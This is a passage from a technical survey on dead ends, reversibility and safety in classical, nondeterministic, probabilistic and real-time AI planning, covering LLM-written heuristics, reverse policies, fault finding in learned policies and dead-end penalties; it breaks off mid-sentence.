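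Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single steps but helped little with questions about reachability. To find out why, Huang and colleagues gave one 27-billion-parameter model a correct list of everything reachable. Its score on reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 percent. When they instead asked it to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35 percent, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly. Whenever the program's list was correct, the final answer was too. They didn't test the largest proprietary models, which may do better.

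### Dead-end tests written by language models

A language model can instead write a heuristic once for a whole domain, and a planner can run it on every task without calling the model again. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) found that these heuristics often guide a planner better than general-purpose ones. The method generates 25 heuristics per domain and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks.

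*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* gives the model more specific feedback. A program checks on the training tasks whether moving to states with ever lower heuristic values always leads to the goal. If it doesn't, the model receives the state where the check failed and writes a new version of the heuristic. If that state has no applicable action, the feedback includes advice to give it the value infinity. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this took an average of 3.4 versions per domain.

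The resulting heuristics solved an average of 623 out of 900 test tasks without any backtracking. Only one of 2,700 runs got stuck in a state with no better successor. This is impressive because most test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, but about 830 runs reached the time limit and might have got stuck later. Each run also follows a single path, while the property concerns every path along which the heuristic values fall. As the paper points out, passing the check on training tasks does not prove that a heuristic has the property on other tasks.

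*LeanPlan* partly closes this gap with machine-checked proofs that its heuristics are admissible. The model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the heuristics and proofs for 13 domains. The Spanner heuristic includes the same test for too few spanners that Ståhlberg and colleagues' program learned. With this heuristic, *LeanPlan* solved 72 of 90 Spanner tasks, while the leading optimal planner Scorpion solved 30. For Floortile, the model wrote a test of whether a robot can still reach a position to paint each remaining tile, but *LeanPlan* and Scorpion each solved 20 tasks.

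Heuristic values in *LeanPlan* are whole numbers, so 2^40 stands for infinity. If a state gets this value, the proof guarantees only that it has no plan with fewer than 2^40 actions, about 1.1 trillion. This doesn't strictly prove that the state is a dead end, but for practical purposes it rules out false alarms. An admissible heuristic can still miss dead ends. For example, a heuristic that is always zero is admissible but recognizes none.

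Before using a heuristic, the planner checks whether the task meets the proof's assumptions and rejects the task if it doesn't. This addresses the problem of the two-way corridor, because the planner no longer misjudges tasks outside these assumptions. It rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also uncovered an error in the competition's training data, a Floortile task in which a tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it.

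## Actions with uncertain outcomes

In the file and backup domain, restore always brings a deleted file back, but on a real computer it may fail. We can try again if a failed attempt leaves the backup intact, but if it can destroy the backup, the file may be lost permanently. Fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning can model both cases by giving restore a second possible outcome. We then have to decide whether a chance of getting the file back is enough to call the deletion reversible.

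### Weak and strong reversibility

With uncertain outcomes, the way back is normally a policy instead of a fixed sequence, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. In their 2024 paper, Med and colleagues distinguish two cases. An action *a* is

- weakly reversible in a state *s* if some policy can lead from each possible outcome of *a* back to *s* and stop there, provided that things go well
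- strongly reversible in *s* if some policy is sure to return to *s* eventually, whichever outcomes occur.

Let τ(Π, *s′*) be the set of states in which the policy Π can stop if it starts in *s′*. Weak reversibility requires that *s* ∈ τ(Π, *s′*) for every outcome *s′* of *a*. Strong reversibility requires that τ(Π, *s′*) = {*s*} and that *s* remains reachable from every state the policy can pass through.

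The word "eventually" depends on a fairness assumption, that an action repeated indefinitely in the same state keeps producing each of its possible outcomes. If a failed restore leaves the backup intact, deleting a backed-up file is strongly reversible, because the policy can repeat restore until it works. If a failed restore can destroy the backup, the deletion is only weakly reversible. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for a network connection that drops at random, but not for a full disk, where restore fails every time. If the model treats that kind of failure as random, a proof of strong reversibility is little evidence that the action can be undone in practice.

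Med and colleagues use the example of airing a room. The action "vent" requires a closed window and opens both the window and the door. Two other actions can help to undo it:

- close-door either closes the door or does nothing
- close-window either closes the window or breaks it, and no action repairs a broken window.

Suppose the door and window were both closed at the start. After venting, a policy can close the door, trying repeatedly if necessary, and then close the window. This may restore the room or leave it with a broken window, so vent is weakly but not strongly reversible. Now suppose the window can break only in a draught, so that closing it is safe once the door is closed. The same policy is then sure to restore the room, and vent is strongly reversible in this state. But if the door was already open before venting, restoring the room is still not guaranteed, because no action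 opens the door alone. The policy would have to close the window while the door is open, which could break the window.

An action is irreversible in a state if no policy can lead back from all of its outcomes, so a single outcome with no way back is enough, however unlikely it is. In the original version of the example, close-window is irreversible because the agent can reopen the window if it closes but has no way back if it breaks.

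### Why reverse policies may not combine

Tossing a coin is strongly reversible. If the coin showed heads before the toss, one can keep tossing it until it shows heads again, and the same works for tails. However, no single policy works in both cases, so tossing is universally reversible but not uniformly reversible. A policy's next action depends only on the current state, not on which side was up originally. Combining the two policies gives one that tosses the coin whether it shows heads or tails, and therefore never stops.

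In general, a reverse policy must stop in every state that it is supposed to restore. We can merge two weak reverse policies as long as neither continues from a state where the other has to stop. Merging strong policies is safe if, in addition, there is no state in which both act. Otherwise, the merged policy might start by following one of them, switch to the other, and return to the wrong state.

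Weak reversibility can be uniform even when an action destroys information. Med and colleagues give the example of a bowling machine that sets all the pins upright. Ten pins have 1,024 possible arrangements before the reset, and no record remains of which one it was. The policy "roll the ball once" could still reproduce any of them by chance, so the reset is weakly universally uniformly reversible, although the policy is not a reliable way to recover a particular arrangement.

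The difficulty of merging policies also affects how hard it is to decide reversibility. In 2025, Med and colleagues proved the following results, which hold for both universal reversibility and φ-reversibility:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Weak, uniform or not | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong, not uniform | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strong and uniform | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Weak reversibility is no harder than reversibility without uncertainty, because a program only has to find one path back from each outcome that works if later actions have the right outcomes. Requiring one policy for all states adds only the condition that no path passes through a state where the policy has to stop. Paths may otherwise cross, because a policy in this framework may allow several actions in the same state.

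Checking strong reversibility requires solving a FOND planning task for each starting state. Each task can take exponential time, and there can be exponentially many of them, but the total time is still exponential, since 2^*n* · 2^*n* = 2^(2*n*).

For strong uniform reversibility, a program could guess a policy and check it in exponential time, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Finding the policy may be harder than checking it. If the ways back to two different starting states meet in some state *t*, the policy can't guarantee a return to the right starting state from *t*, so the program has to find ways back that never meet. Nobody has shown whether exponential time is enough to find them.

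### A test on 20 domains

In the 2024 paper, Med and colleagues took one task from each of 20 FOND domains and tried to classify every ground action in each task. They looked for universal uniform reversibility, which means that a single policy undoes the action whatever state it was applied in.

As with deterministic actions, strong universal uniform reversibility is impossible if an action changes a variable that its precondition doesn't mention. For the remaining actions, the program looked for a way to reverse each one using only the variables in its precondition. It tested weak reversibility by treating each outcome as a separate action that a classical planner could choose, and strong reversibility with a FOND planner. It tested for irreversibility by projecting the task onto the variables that the action mentions, much as Chrpa and colleagues do for actions with one outcome.

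Unlike in the deterministic case, a suitable policy may exist even if this search fails. Suppose a truck has driven from A to B, and a sign in B shows whether the road back to A or the road through C is open. A single policy of taking whichever road the sign shows to be open covers both cases, even though the precondition for driving to B doesn't mention the sign.

The table's second column is the average of the percentages for the 20 domains, and the third is calculated from all 1,859 actions together.

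| Result | Average over domains | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Universally irreversible | 33% | 159 (9%) |
| Weakly universally uniformly reversible | 35% | 888 (48%) |
| Strongly universally uniformly reversible (also counted as weakly) | 32% | 885 (48%) |
| Undecided | 32% | 812 (44%) |

The program classified an average of 68 percent of the actions in each domain, but only 56 percent of all the actions taken together. The figures differ because the average gives a small domain as much weight as a large one. Climber has three actions, all irreversible, while ZenoTravel has 740, none of which the program found to be irreversible. The share of irreversible actions is therefore almost four times as high in the average across domains as in the count of all actions. The count of all actions isn't a better estimate of how common irreversible actions are, because it depends on which task the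 researchers happened to choose from each domain.

The program found 888 actions to be reversible. For each of them, it found a guaranteed way back from every outcome, and it could merge these into one policy for all but three actions. Most of the undecided actions change a variable missing from their precondition, and the program had no test for weak reversibility in such cases. In Blocksworld, it left 185 of 190 actions undecided. Speed was not the problem, since each of the tests took less than a fifth of a second on average.

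### Dead ends and forbidden actions

In FOND planning, a dead end usually means a state from which no policy is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually, again assuming fairness. Hofmann and Geffner's labelling algorithm finds all such states in small tasks by exploring every state, which is impossible in large tasks.

The planner PRP learns about dead ends as it encounters them. *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), by Muise, McIlraith and Beck, illustrates this with Triangle Tireworld, in which a car has to drive from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Any drive may cause a flat tire, and only some places have a spare. The direct route passes through places without one, while a longer route through the third corner always has a spare.

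PRP begins by pretending that it can choose the outcome of each action. It finds an ordinary plan, which may well take the direct route, and then plans for the outcomes that this plan ignored. Suppose one of these is a flat tire at a place X without a spare. The planner then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds no plan from this state, even if it can choose all the outcomes, and records a dead end.
2. It removes facts from the description of the dead end for as long as the delete relaxation still has no plan. What remains is that the car is at X with a flat tire and no spare.
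3. It works backwards through every action that has an outcome matching this description. If the car is one road away from X with intact tires, and X has no spare, driving to X is now forbidden.
4. It discards the policy and starts again, avoiding all forbidden combinations of states and actions.

Generalizing the dead end saves a great deal of work. In a network of 15 places, a single description covers all 2^14 = 16,384 possible combinations of spares at the other 14 places.

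The backward step, called regression, finds the conditions under which a given outcome of an action would produce the dead end. These include everything the action requires, plus any facts of the dead end that the outcome doesn't make true. If the outcome causes a flat tire, for example, the conditions include the missing spare but not the flat tire. PRP forbids the action in any state where these conditions hold for at least one outcome, because the agent can't choose the outcome.

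A state in which every action is forbidden is itself a dead end, so prohibitions can spread backwards from one state to another. The delete relaxation misses many dead ends, but PRP is still complete. If PRP can't generalize a dead end, it records the whole state. Muise and colleagues proved that PRP eventually finds a policy that guarantees success, if one exists.

Its successor PR2, which Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023) describe in *PRP Rebooted*, uses dead ends more aggressively. As soon as it finds one, it stops extending the parts of the policy that it will have to discard. Before it accepts a plan, it checks whether an unexpected outcome of any step would lead straight to a dead end. Its heuristic penalizes actions that may be forbidden but doesn't exclude them, because an action forbidden now may be allowed later, and excluding it could make a solvable state look like a dead end.

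Muise and colleagues compared five planners on 800 tasks from 18 domains, with an hour and 4 GB of memory per task. Each planner's score is the sum of the shares of tasks it solved in each domain, so the maximum is 18. PR2 scored 17.75, PRP 13.65 and the next best planner, Paladinus, 11.34. Without the penalty for forbidden actions, PR2's score fell by 2.84, and without the check for unexpected outcomes it fell by 1.57. Stopping early contributed 0.74, all in one domain. The researchers left out ten tasks that no policy is guaranteed to solve, so the scores don't measure how well the planners recognize such tasks.

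### Finding faults in learned policies

A planner such as PR2 can avoid dead ends while it constructs a policy, but a policy from a neural network trained by trial and error may come with no guarantee of avoiding them. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) look for the decisions that make such a policy dangerous.

The definition of a safe state assumes that somebody has specified which states must never occur, such as a car crash. We can call these fail states. A state is safe if some policy guarantees that no fail state will ever follow, and unsafe otherwise. A car that is too close to a wall to brake in time is already in an unsafe state, although it hasn't crashed yet. The definition doesn't depend on the goal, so a car that has run out of fuel on an empty road may be safe but in a dead end.

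A fault is a decision that the learned policy makes in a safe state and that has at least one unsafe outcome. Suppose a car controlled by the policy turns a corner and 27 steps later accelerates towards a wall. The crash was still avoidable after the turn, so turning wasn't the fault. The fault is the decision after which no policy could be guaranteed to avoid the crash. If another vehicle hits the car and no way of driving could have ruled this out, the policy isn't at fault.

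This approach can cover losses that the goal doesn't mention. In the file and backup domain, we could classify any state in which a document has neither a file nor a backup as a fail state. Deleting the only copy would then be a fault whatever the goal is, while making a first backup would not. However, somebody has to list the unacceptable losses beforehand.

To find faults, Jain and colleagues first simulate the policy and choose outcomes that seem to bring it closer to a fail state. When a run ends in one, they go backwards through the run and determine which states were safe. In experiments with 13 sets of benchmark tasks, their best method found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. (A run that starts in an unsafe state may contain no fault at all.)

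They also tested whether changing at most one decision per run was enough to make the policy safe. Proving this often took longer than finding any safe policy, because many safe policies run in a cycle. If the cycle includes a changed decision, the policy repeats the change on every pass and exceeds the limit.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

The best method in these experiments, TarjanSafe, is a depth-first search. In each state, it tries an action and examines the outcomes one by one. If an outcome is unsafe, it tries another action, and if no action is left, it marks the state as unsafe. When an outcome leads back to a state it is still examining, it temporarily assumes that this state is safe. It can't record the states on such a cycle as safe until it has finished examining the state where the cycle began, because that state may still turn out to be unsafe.

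*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that this caution can take exponential time. The paper's example has a starting state, *d* layers of two states each, and a final state that leads back to the start. Each state has one action, which can lead to either state in the next layer or, from the last layer, leads to the final state.

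No fail state is reachable, so every state is safe. But every state lies on a cycle through the starting state, so TarjanSafe can't confirm that any of them is safe until the search ends. Whenever it reaches a state by a different path, it examines the state again. With *d* layers, there are 2^*d* paths through only 2*d* + 2 states. For 30 layers, that is more than a billion paths through 62 states.

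An algorithm could instead start from the fail states and work backwards, marking a state as unsafe once every action available in it has at least one unsafe outcome. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions between states. But in the benchmark tasks, the number of fail states is exponential in the size of the model, and the program ran out of memory just listing them. A compact representation of sets of states didn't help either, because it became too large after a few steps.

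The new algorithm, iPI, keeps the forward search but divides it into passes:

1. Starting from the state in question, it tries actions in a fixed order and visits each state at most once per pass. If it comes to a state again, it provisionally accepts it.
2. If every action in a state has an outcome known to be unsafe, it marks the state as unsafe permanently.
3. If it has encountered no unsafe state during the pass, the starting state is safe. If it has marked the starting state as unsafe, it stops as well. Otherwise, it begins another pass.

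iPI may need several passes because it can provisionally accept a state that leads back to one it later finds unsafe. Each inconclusive pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so *n* states require at most about *n* passes. If there are *m* actions with up to *b* outcomes each, the total time is at most proportional to *b* · *m* · *n*. In the example with 30 layers, a single pass through the 62 states is enough.

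Schmalz and Jain found no significant difference between the two algorithms on scaled-up versions of the earlier benchmarks. Most decisions took less than a second, although some tasks had 80 integer variables. Both algorithms usually found a safe cycle quickly or soon proved that there was none.

Schmalz and Jain then added a domain based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird repeatedly crosses a course with obstacles. Each move up or down may or may not also carry the bird forward, so many different paths lead to the same states. For safe states in this domain, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. Unsafe states showed no such difference, because the search could stop before following all the paths. Schmalz and Jain designed the domain to be difficult for TarjanSafe, so the results confirm the theorem but don't show how often such tasks arise in practice.

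Once a fault is known, one can try to repair the policy. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues do this in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* for policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They change the trees' outputs as little as possible while ensuring that the policy no longer chooses the faulty action in the states concerned. Then they search for new faults and repeat the process.

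With very few exceptions across 13 domains, repairing the faults found by the search substantially reduced the share of initial states from which the policy could fail, without making the policy worse at reaching the goal. The repairs also carried over to similar faults that the search had not found. A separate program proved some of the final policies safe, but it often ran out of time.

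## Probabilistic planning when dead ends cannot be avoided

A FOND planner searches for a policy that is sure to reach the goal eventually, but some tasks have no such policy. For example, every flight carries a small risk of a crash, and any attempt to repair a failing disk might destroy it. The agent still has to choose, and a 1 percent risk of failure is better than a 10 percent risk. FOND planning can't represent that difference because it doesn't use probabilities.

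Probabilistic planning also uses "dead end" more narrowly, to mean a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. A state from which the best policy succeeds 99 percent of the time is not a dead end in this sense, although Hofmann and Geffner would call it one.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

The usual model is the stochastic shortest path problem. It has a finite set of states, some of which are goals, and a cost *C*(*s*, *a*) for applying action *a* in state *s*. The probability that this leads to state *s′* is *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Once the agent reaches a goal, it stays there and pays nothing more. The aim is to find a policy with the lowest expected total cost. If *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from *s*, then *J* is 0 in goal states, and in all other states it satisfies the Bellman equation:

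*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *J*(*s′*)],

where the sum covers all states *s′*. An algorithm called value iteration starts with arbitrary values for *J* and keeps recalculating them with this equation until they settle.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) explain in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that the definition of a stochastic shortest-path problem has two conditions. First, some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, which rules out dead ends. Second, any policy that may fail to reach the goal from a state must have infinite expected cost there, which keeps the agent from waiting forever at no cost.

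Suppose an agent can deliver a package by one of two routes. The fast route costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the slow route costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.99. Failure on either route leads to a dead end, where the agent can only keep taking useless steps that cost 1 each. The expected cost is 1 + 0.1 · ∞ for the fast route and 10 + 0.01 · ∞ for the slow route. Both are infinite, so expected cost can't distinguish the routes, even though one fails ten times as often. If the useless steps were free, the expected costs would be 1 and 10, which ignore the risk of failure.

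### Dead ends that a policy can avoid

Kolobov and colleagues relax the first condition in three ways. The mildest relaxation applies when the initial state is known and some policy is sure to reach the goal from there. That policy has a finite cost, so expected cost is still a useful criterion, even if other policies lead to dead ends.

Value iteration still fails, because it also updates the dead ends, whose values grow forever. Heuristic search avoids this problem by starting with values that are too low and updating only the states that the policy with the lowest estimated cost can reach. As the value of a dead end rises, the estimated costs of policies that may lead there also rise, until the search drops those policies. Some existing algorithms need a small change so that they don't update one dead end forever.

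### Putting a price on failure

If no policy can avoid all risk, one can assign a finite penalty *D* to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has bought an expensive ticket to a concert in another city and remembers the concert only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline costs much less, but the traveler may miss a connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to take the airline.

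If a planner simply adds a penalty *D* when the agent enters a dead end, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may look worse than a dead end. Suppose *D* is 100 and the only action in some state costs 1.01, leading to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 · 100 = 100.01, which is more than the dead-end penalty of 100. Kolobov and colleagues show that such cases exist however large *D* is.

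They therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying *D*. No state then costs more than *D*, and the equation becomes

*J*(*s*) = min{*D*, min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *J*(*s′*)]}.

This amounts to adding an action with cost *D* that leads directly to a goal, similar to the "give up" action of Daum and colleagues. Every state then has a guaranteed path to a goal, so the standard algorithms work again.

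In the delivery example, the fast route costs 1 + 0.1*D* and the slow route costs 10 + 0.01*D*. They tie when 0.09*D* = 9, or *D* = 100.

| Penalty *D* | Fast route | Slow route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10.01 | Give up, at a cost of 1 |
| 50 | 6.00 | 10.50 | Fast route |
| 100 | 11.00 | 11.00 | Tie |
| 500 | 51.00 | 15.00 | Slow route |

When two policies have the same expected cost, a planner may return either, however much their risks differ. Kolobov and colleagues describe a choice between an action that costs 1 but succeeds only half the time and one that costs 3 and always succeeds. With a dead-end penalty of *D* = 4, both have an expected cost of 3.

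### Success first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues consider a finite penalty inappropriate for an ascent of Mount Everest, because climbers may regard the cost of dying as infinite. With an infinite penalty, every policy again has infinite expected cost. They therefore compare policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, and break ties by the average cost of the successful runs. In the delivery example, this criterion always selects the slow route, and would do so even if that route cost a million and succeeded with probability 0.9001.

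The calculation has two stages. The first finds *P*\*(*s*), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state. The second keeps only the actions that achieve this probability, removes the dead ends and replaces each transition probability with

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *P*\*(*s′*) / *P*\*(*s*).

This is the probability of moving to *s′*, given that the run eventually succeeds. The result is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

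Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, proposed the same ranking for a more general class of problems, in which actions can have negative costs (rewards). In one of his examples, a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and has an expected cost of 1.1 over all runs. A second policy collects a reward of 1 at the first step but reaches the goal with probability only 0.05, and its expected cost is −0.9. Minimizing expected cost selects the second policy, whereas comparing probabilities of success before costs selects the 0.95 policy.

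The example also includes an action that does nothing, so after applying it the agent still has a 0.95 chance of success. An algorithm that judges actions one step at a time would rate waiting as highly as acting, but an agent that always waits never reaches the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm therefore requires every action outside the goal to have a positive cost. Waiting forever then has infinite cost, so the second stage rejects it.

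Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite penalty, which ranks policies by success first. In the delivery example, the threshold is 100. They tested both approaches on 21 competition problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. With *D* = 500, the finite penalty always produced a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and it was at least ten times faster than the infinite penalty. Raising *D* to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the heuristics identified most dead ends immediately.

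The success-first method was slowest compared with the other method when some policy could avoid all the dead ends. It had to prove that success was certain, which could require examining every reachable state. Planners for ordinary stochastic shortest path problems skip this proof because they assume that such a policy exists.

### Who chooses the penalty

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose *D*. They looked at each test problem and picked a value that seemed easy to justify. That approach is reasonable for the concert, where the traveler bears the loss and knows what the ticket cost. It is harder to justify when one person sets the penalty and somebody else suffers the failure.

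The penalty *D* sets how much extra cost the planner will accept to avoid one failure. Over 1,000 deliveries, the fast route fails about 100 times and the slow one about 10 times, but the slow route costs 9,000 more. With *D* = 50, the planner chooses the fast route, accepting about 90 more failures to save 9,000. An operator who pays for the deliveries but not for the lost packages has an incentive to set *D* too low.

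Ranking plans first by probability of success removes the need to set a penalty for failure, but it has a serious drawback if failure can do harm. Suppose an attempt on Everest succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise kills the climbers. Staying at base camp has a success probability of 0, so the criterion ranks the climb higher. It treats missing the summit as infinitely bad, whether the climbers die or stay safe. The finite penalty also treats these outcomes alike, because giving up incurs the same penalty *D* as a fatal accident. The modeler could make a safe retreat preferable by treating it as another way to finish, with a cost well below *D*.

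A related problem is that averaging costs only over successful runs ignores what happens after a failure. Teichteil-Königsbuch considers this an advantage, and demonstrates it in a grid where doors can close permanently and trap the agent. One route is more direct and less risky, but if a door closes there, each later move costs an extra 3, compared with an extra 1 on the other route. Planners that minimized discounted cost, which gives later costs less weight, had a lower probability of success than his algorithm because they also counted the costs of failed runs.

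If those extra costs represent damage to other people, the agent should take them into account. The less risky way may still be better, since failures there are rarer, but a planner using the success-first criterion never weighs the rarer failures against the extra damage. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) presents a method that minimizes a cost that includes runs ending in dead ends, but only among the policies with the highest probability of success. The method was up to ten times faster than the previous best. It could choose the less damaging of two equally risky routes, but it would not accept a slightly higher risk of failure to prevent much greater damage.

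### Why replanning isn't enough

A much simpler approach is to ignore the probabilities, make an ordinary plan and make a new one whenever something unexpected happens. The planner FF-Replan does this, using FF to find the plans. It won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, to the surprise of its own developers. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe two ways of removing the uncertainty:

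- The single-outcome version keeps one outcome of each action, usually the most likely one, and ignores the rest.
- The all-outcomes version lets the planner choose each action's outcome, as PRP does when it looks for a plan.

Both versions work well if mistakes are easy to correct. In a version of Blocksworld where the robot sometimes drops a block, it can pick the block up again. But replanning can't help after a dead end, because no plan reaches the goal from there. In the delivery example, the most likely outcome of either route is success, so the single-outcome version treats both as safe. The all-outcomes version lets the planner choose each action's outcome, so it ignores the risk of the fast route too.

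Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, investigated when this loss of information matters, and called the problems where it does "probabilistically interesting". According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), such a problem must have several paths to the goal, a choice between them, and a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing well. Each action the agent chooses between must also be able to lead to the goal, since even a simple planner would avoid one that can't.

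In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work but takes one more step than climbing down alone, which has a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Both of FF-Replan's methods produce a plan to climb down if they look for the shortest plan.

A third method keeps all the outcomes but gives an outcome with probability *p* the cost −log *p*. The plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as intended, so the person calls for help. This method would also choose the slow delivery route. It still fails on other problems because it considers only one path at a time. Suppose one tool restores a file with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys the backup, while another succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing. The method chooses the first tool because 0.6 is greater than 0.3, even though repeating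 the second would eventually restore the file with certainty.

The competition results depend heavily on the test problems. In three of the 2004 domains with dead ends, both versions of FF-Replan failed in most runs. One of these was Exploding Blocksworld, in which blocks can explode and destroy what is beneath them, but the all-outcomes version was the only planner that solved it. On the 2006 problems, the all-outcomes version did better than every official entrant in three of the five domains with dead ends, including Exploding Blocksworld. Yoon and colleagues found that the new Exploding Blocksworld problems required much less care to avoid explosions. In Tireworld, the all-outcomes version succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs, partly because many tasks didn't require a careful choice of route and partly because it was lucky with flat tires. A high success rate on such benchmarks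 is therefore weak evidence that a planner avoids dead ends.

### Guessing nogoods and checking them

Planners that reason about probabilities can spend much of their time exploring dead ends without recognizing them. In the Drive domain, for example, the driver can die in traffic, but the model still allows the car to continue to its destination. The goal requires the driver to arrive alive, so none of these continuations can reach it.

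*SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) presents a program that learns nogoods from the dead ends a planner has encountered. Unlike Steinmetz and Hoffmann's method for deterministic tasks, the program generates a candidate nogood first and then tries to prove it.

Take two documents, a letter and a photo, with the goal of having both files. The program works as follows:

1. It runs an ordinary planner from several states, letting the planner choose the outcomes, and works backwards through each plan to find the conditions under which it can succeed. One condition might be that the letter's backup and the photo's file exist. No state that satisfies such a condition is a dead end.
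2. It builds a candidate nogood that contradicts all of these conditions. To contradict a condition, it negates one of its facts, preferring negations that are common in known dead ends.
3. It tests whether the goal is unreachable from every state that satisfies the candidate but not the goal. To cover all these states at once, the test treats facts that the candidate doesn't mention as both true and false.
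4. If the candidate passes, the program removes any parts that the proof doesn't need.

The candidate "neither the letter's file nor its backup exists" passes the test because nothing can bring the letter back. If the program has seen only plans that start with at least one of the two files, the candidate "neither file exists" contradicts the conditions of all those plans. It is still wrong, because both backups may exist. The test rejects it because the facts it treats as possibly true include the existence of both backups.

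Deciding whether a candidate is a nogood is PSPACE-complete, so a fast test can't be both sound and complete. SixthSense uses a sound test based on a planning graph, which resembles the delete relaxation but also tracks which facts can't be true together. The test may reject a correct nogood, but it never accepts a wrong one, so the planner can safely discard every state that matches an accepted nogood.

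The program first tries to learn after finding only 10 dead ends. It then halves the number of new dead ends it waits for after each success and doubles it after each failure. Very large samples made learning harder because they mixed dead ends with different causes.

Kolobov and colleagues tested SixthSense with two kinds of planner. One used a fast heuristic that missed many dead ends, and the other evaluated states by running a full deterministic planner, which was reliable but slow. SixthSense reduced memory use by up to 90 percent and planning time on large problems by 30 to 50 percent. It also let the planner with the fast heuristic solve some problems that had previously exceeded the 2 GB memory limit. Learning and checking the nogoods almost never took more than 10 percent of the running time, though on small problems this overhead could outweigh the savings.

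In Drive, a single nogood, "the driver is not alive", covers every dead end that still allows actions. Exploding Blocksworld needs up to a few dozen. One covers states in which a block exploded before the robot could move it to its goal position. SixthSense has more difficulty when a block is buried somewhere beneath an exploded block, which the robot can't move. One rule with variables could describe all such cases, but SixthSense needs a separate nogood for each combination of blocks, and each combination is too rare for it to detect.

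### Avoiding the dead ends that can be avoided

A planner that recognizes dead ends quickly must still choose which risks to take. Camacho, Muise and McIlraith (2016), in *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, adapted PRP to find policies with a high probability of success. Given enough time and memory, their planner, ProbPRP, finds a policy that is certain to succeed if one exists. It uses PRP's method of forbidding any action that could lead to a known dead end.

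When some risk is unavoidable, this method is too strict. In the delivery example, it would forbid both routes because either can fail. ProbPRP therefore keeps the best policy found so far and makes a final pass without the prohibitions, filling in actions for states the policy doesn't yet cover. Throughout, it prefers plans with likely outcomes, using the same −log *p* costs as the third replanning method. In the best cases, the final pass raised the success rate by 30 percent.

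The following table shows results for seven Exploding Blocksworld tasks. Value iteration provides the best possible success rate for the first five. Results for the last two are compared with the best result of any entrant in the 2008 competition.

| Task | Best possible or best known | ProbPRP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 54% |
| 3 | 61% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
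| 6 | 98% | 86% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

ProbPRP usually came close to the best rate, but it isn't guaranteed to reach it when dead ends are unavoidable. More planning time didn't always help. On the four largest tasks in the Schedule domain, limiting the main search to five seconds gave considerably better policies than letting it run for 15 minutes. Camacho and colleagues suspect that the policies from the shorter search left the final pass more room for improvement.

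Camacho and colleagues also compared ProbPRP with RFF, a planner that prepares for likely events and replans if something else happens. In Triangle Tireworld, both planners found policies that always reached the goal. They then lowered the probability of a flat tire from 50 to 45 percent, which made every road safer. RFF's success rate fell to 1 percent or less on seven of the tasks, while ProbPRP still found policies that were certain to succeed. RFF planned with only the most likely outcome of each action. At 45 percent, that outcome is an intact tire, which probably explains why RFF stopped preparing for flat ones.

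## Avoiding dead ends while acting in real time

The planners discussed so far could take minutes or even hours before the agent acted, but a car in traffic can't wait that long. In real-time planning, the agent must choose its next action within a fixed time, usually before it has found a complete route to the goal. It plans the next step while carrying out the current one.

Suppose a car has to stop directly in front of a wall 13 cells away. It is moving at four cells per step and can change its speed by one per step. If it accelerates to five, it can no longer avoid the wall, because even with full braking it covers 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 cells in the next four steps. The collision happens in the fourth step, so a planner that looks only three steps ahead doesn't find it, and prefers to accelerate because this brings the car closer to the goal. If the car had kept its speed for one step and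 then braked, it would have stopped after 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells.

Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, measured how often this happens with a standard method called LSS-LRTA\*. It explores a limited number of states around the agent, moves the agent toward the most promising state at the edge of the explored area, and starts again from there. It also corrects its heuristic values along the way, so that the agent doesn't go around in circles forever. In a finite state space without dead ends, this is enough to reach the goal eventually. The tests used two simulated domains with dead ends:

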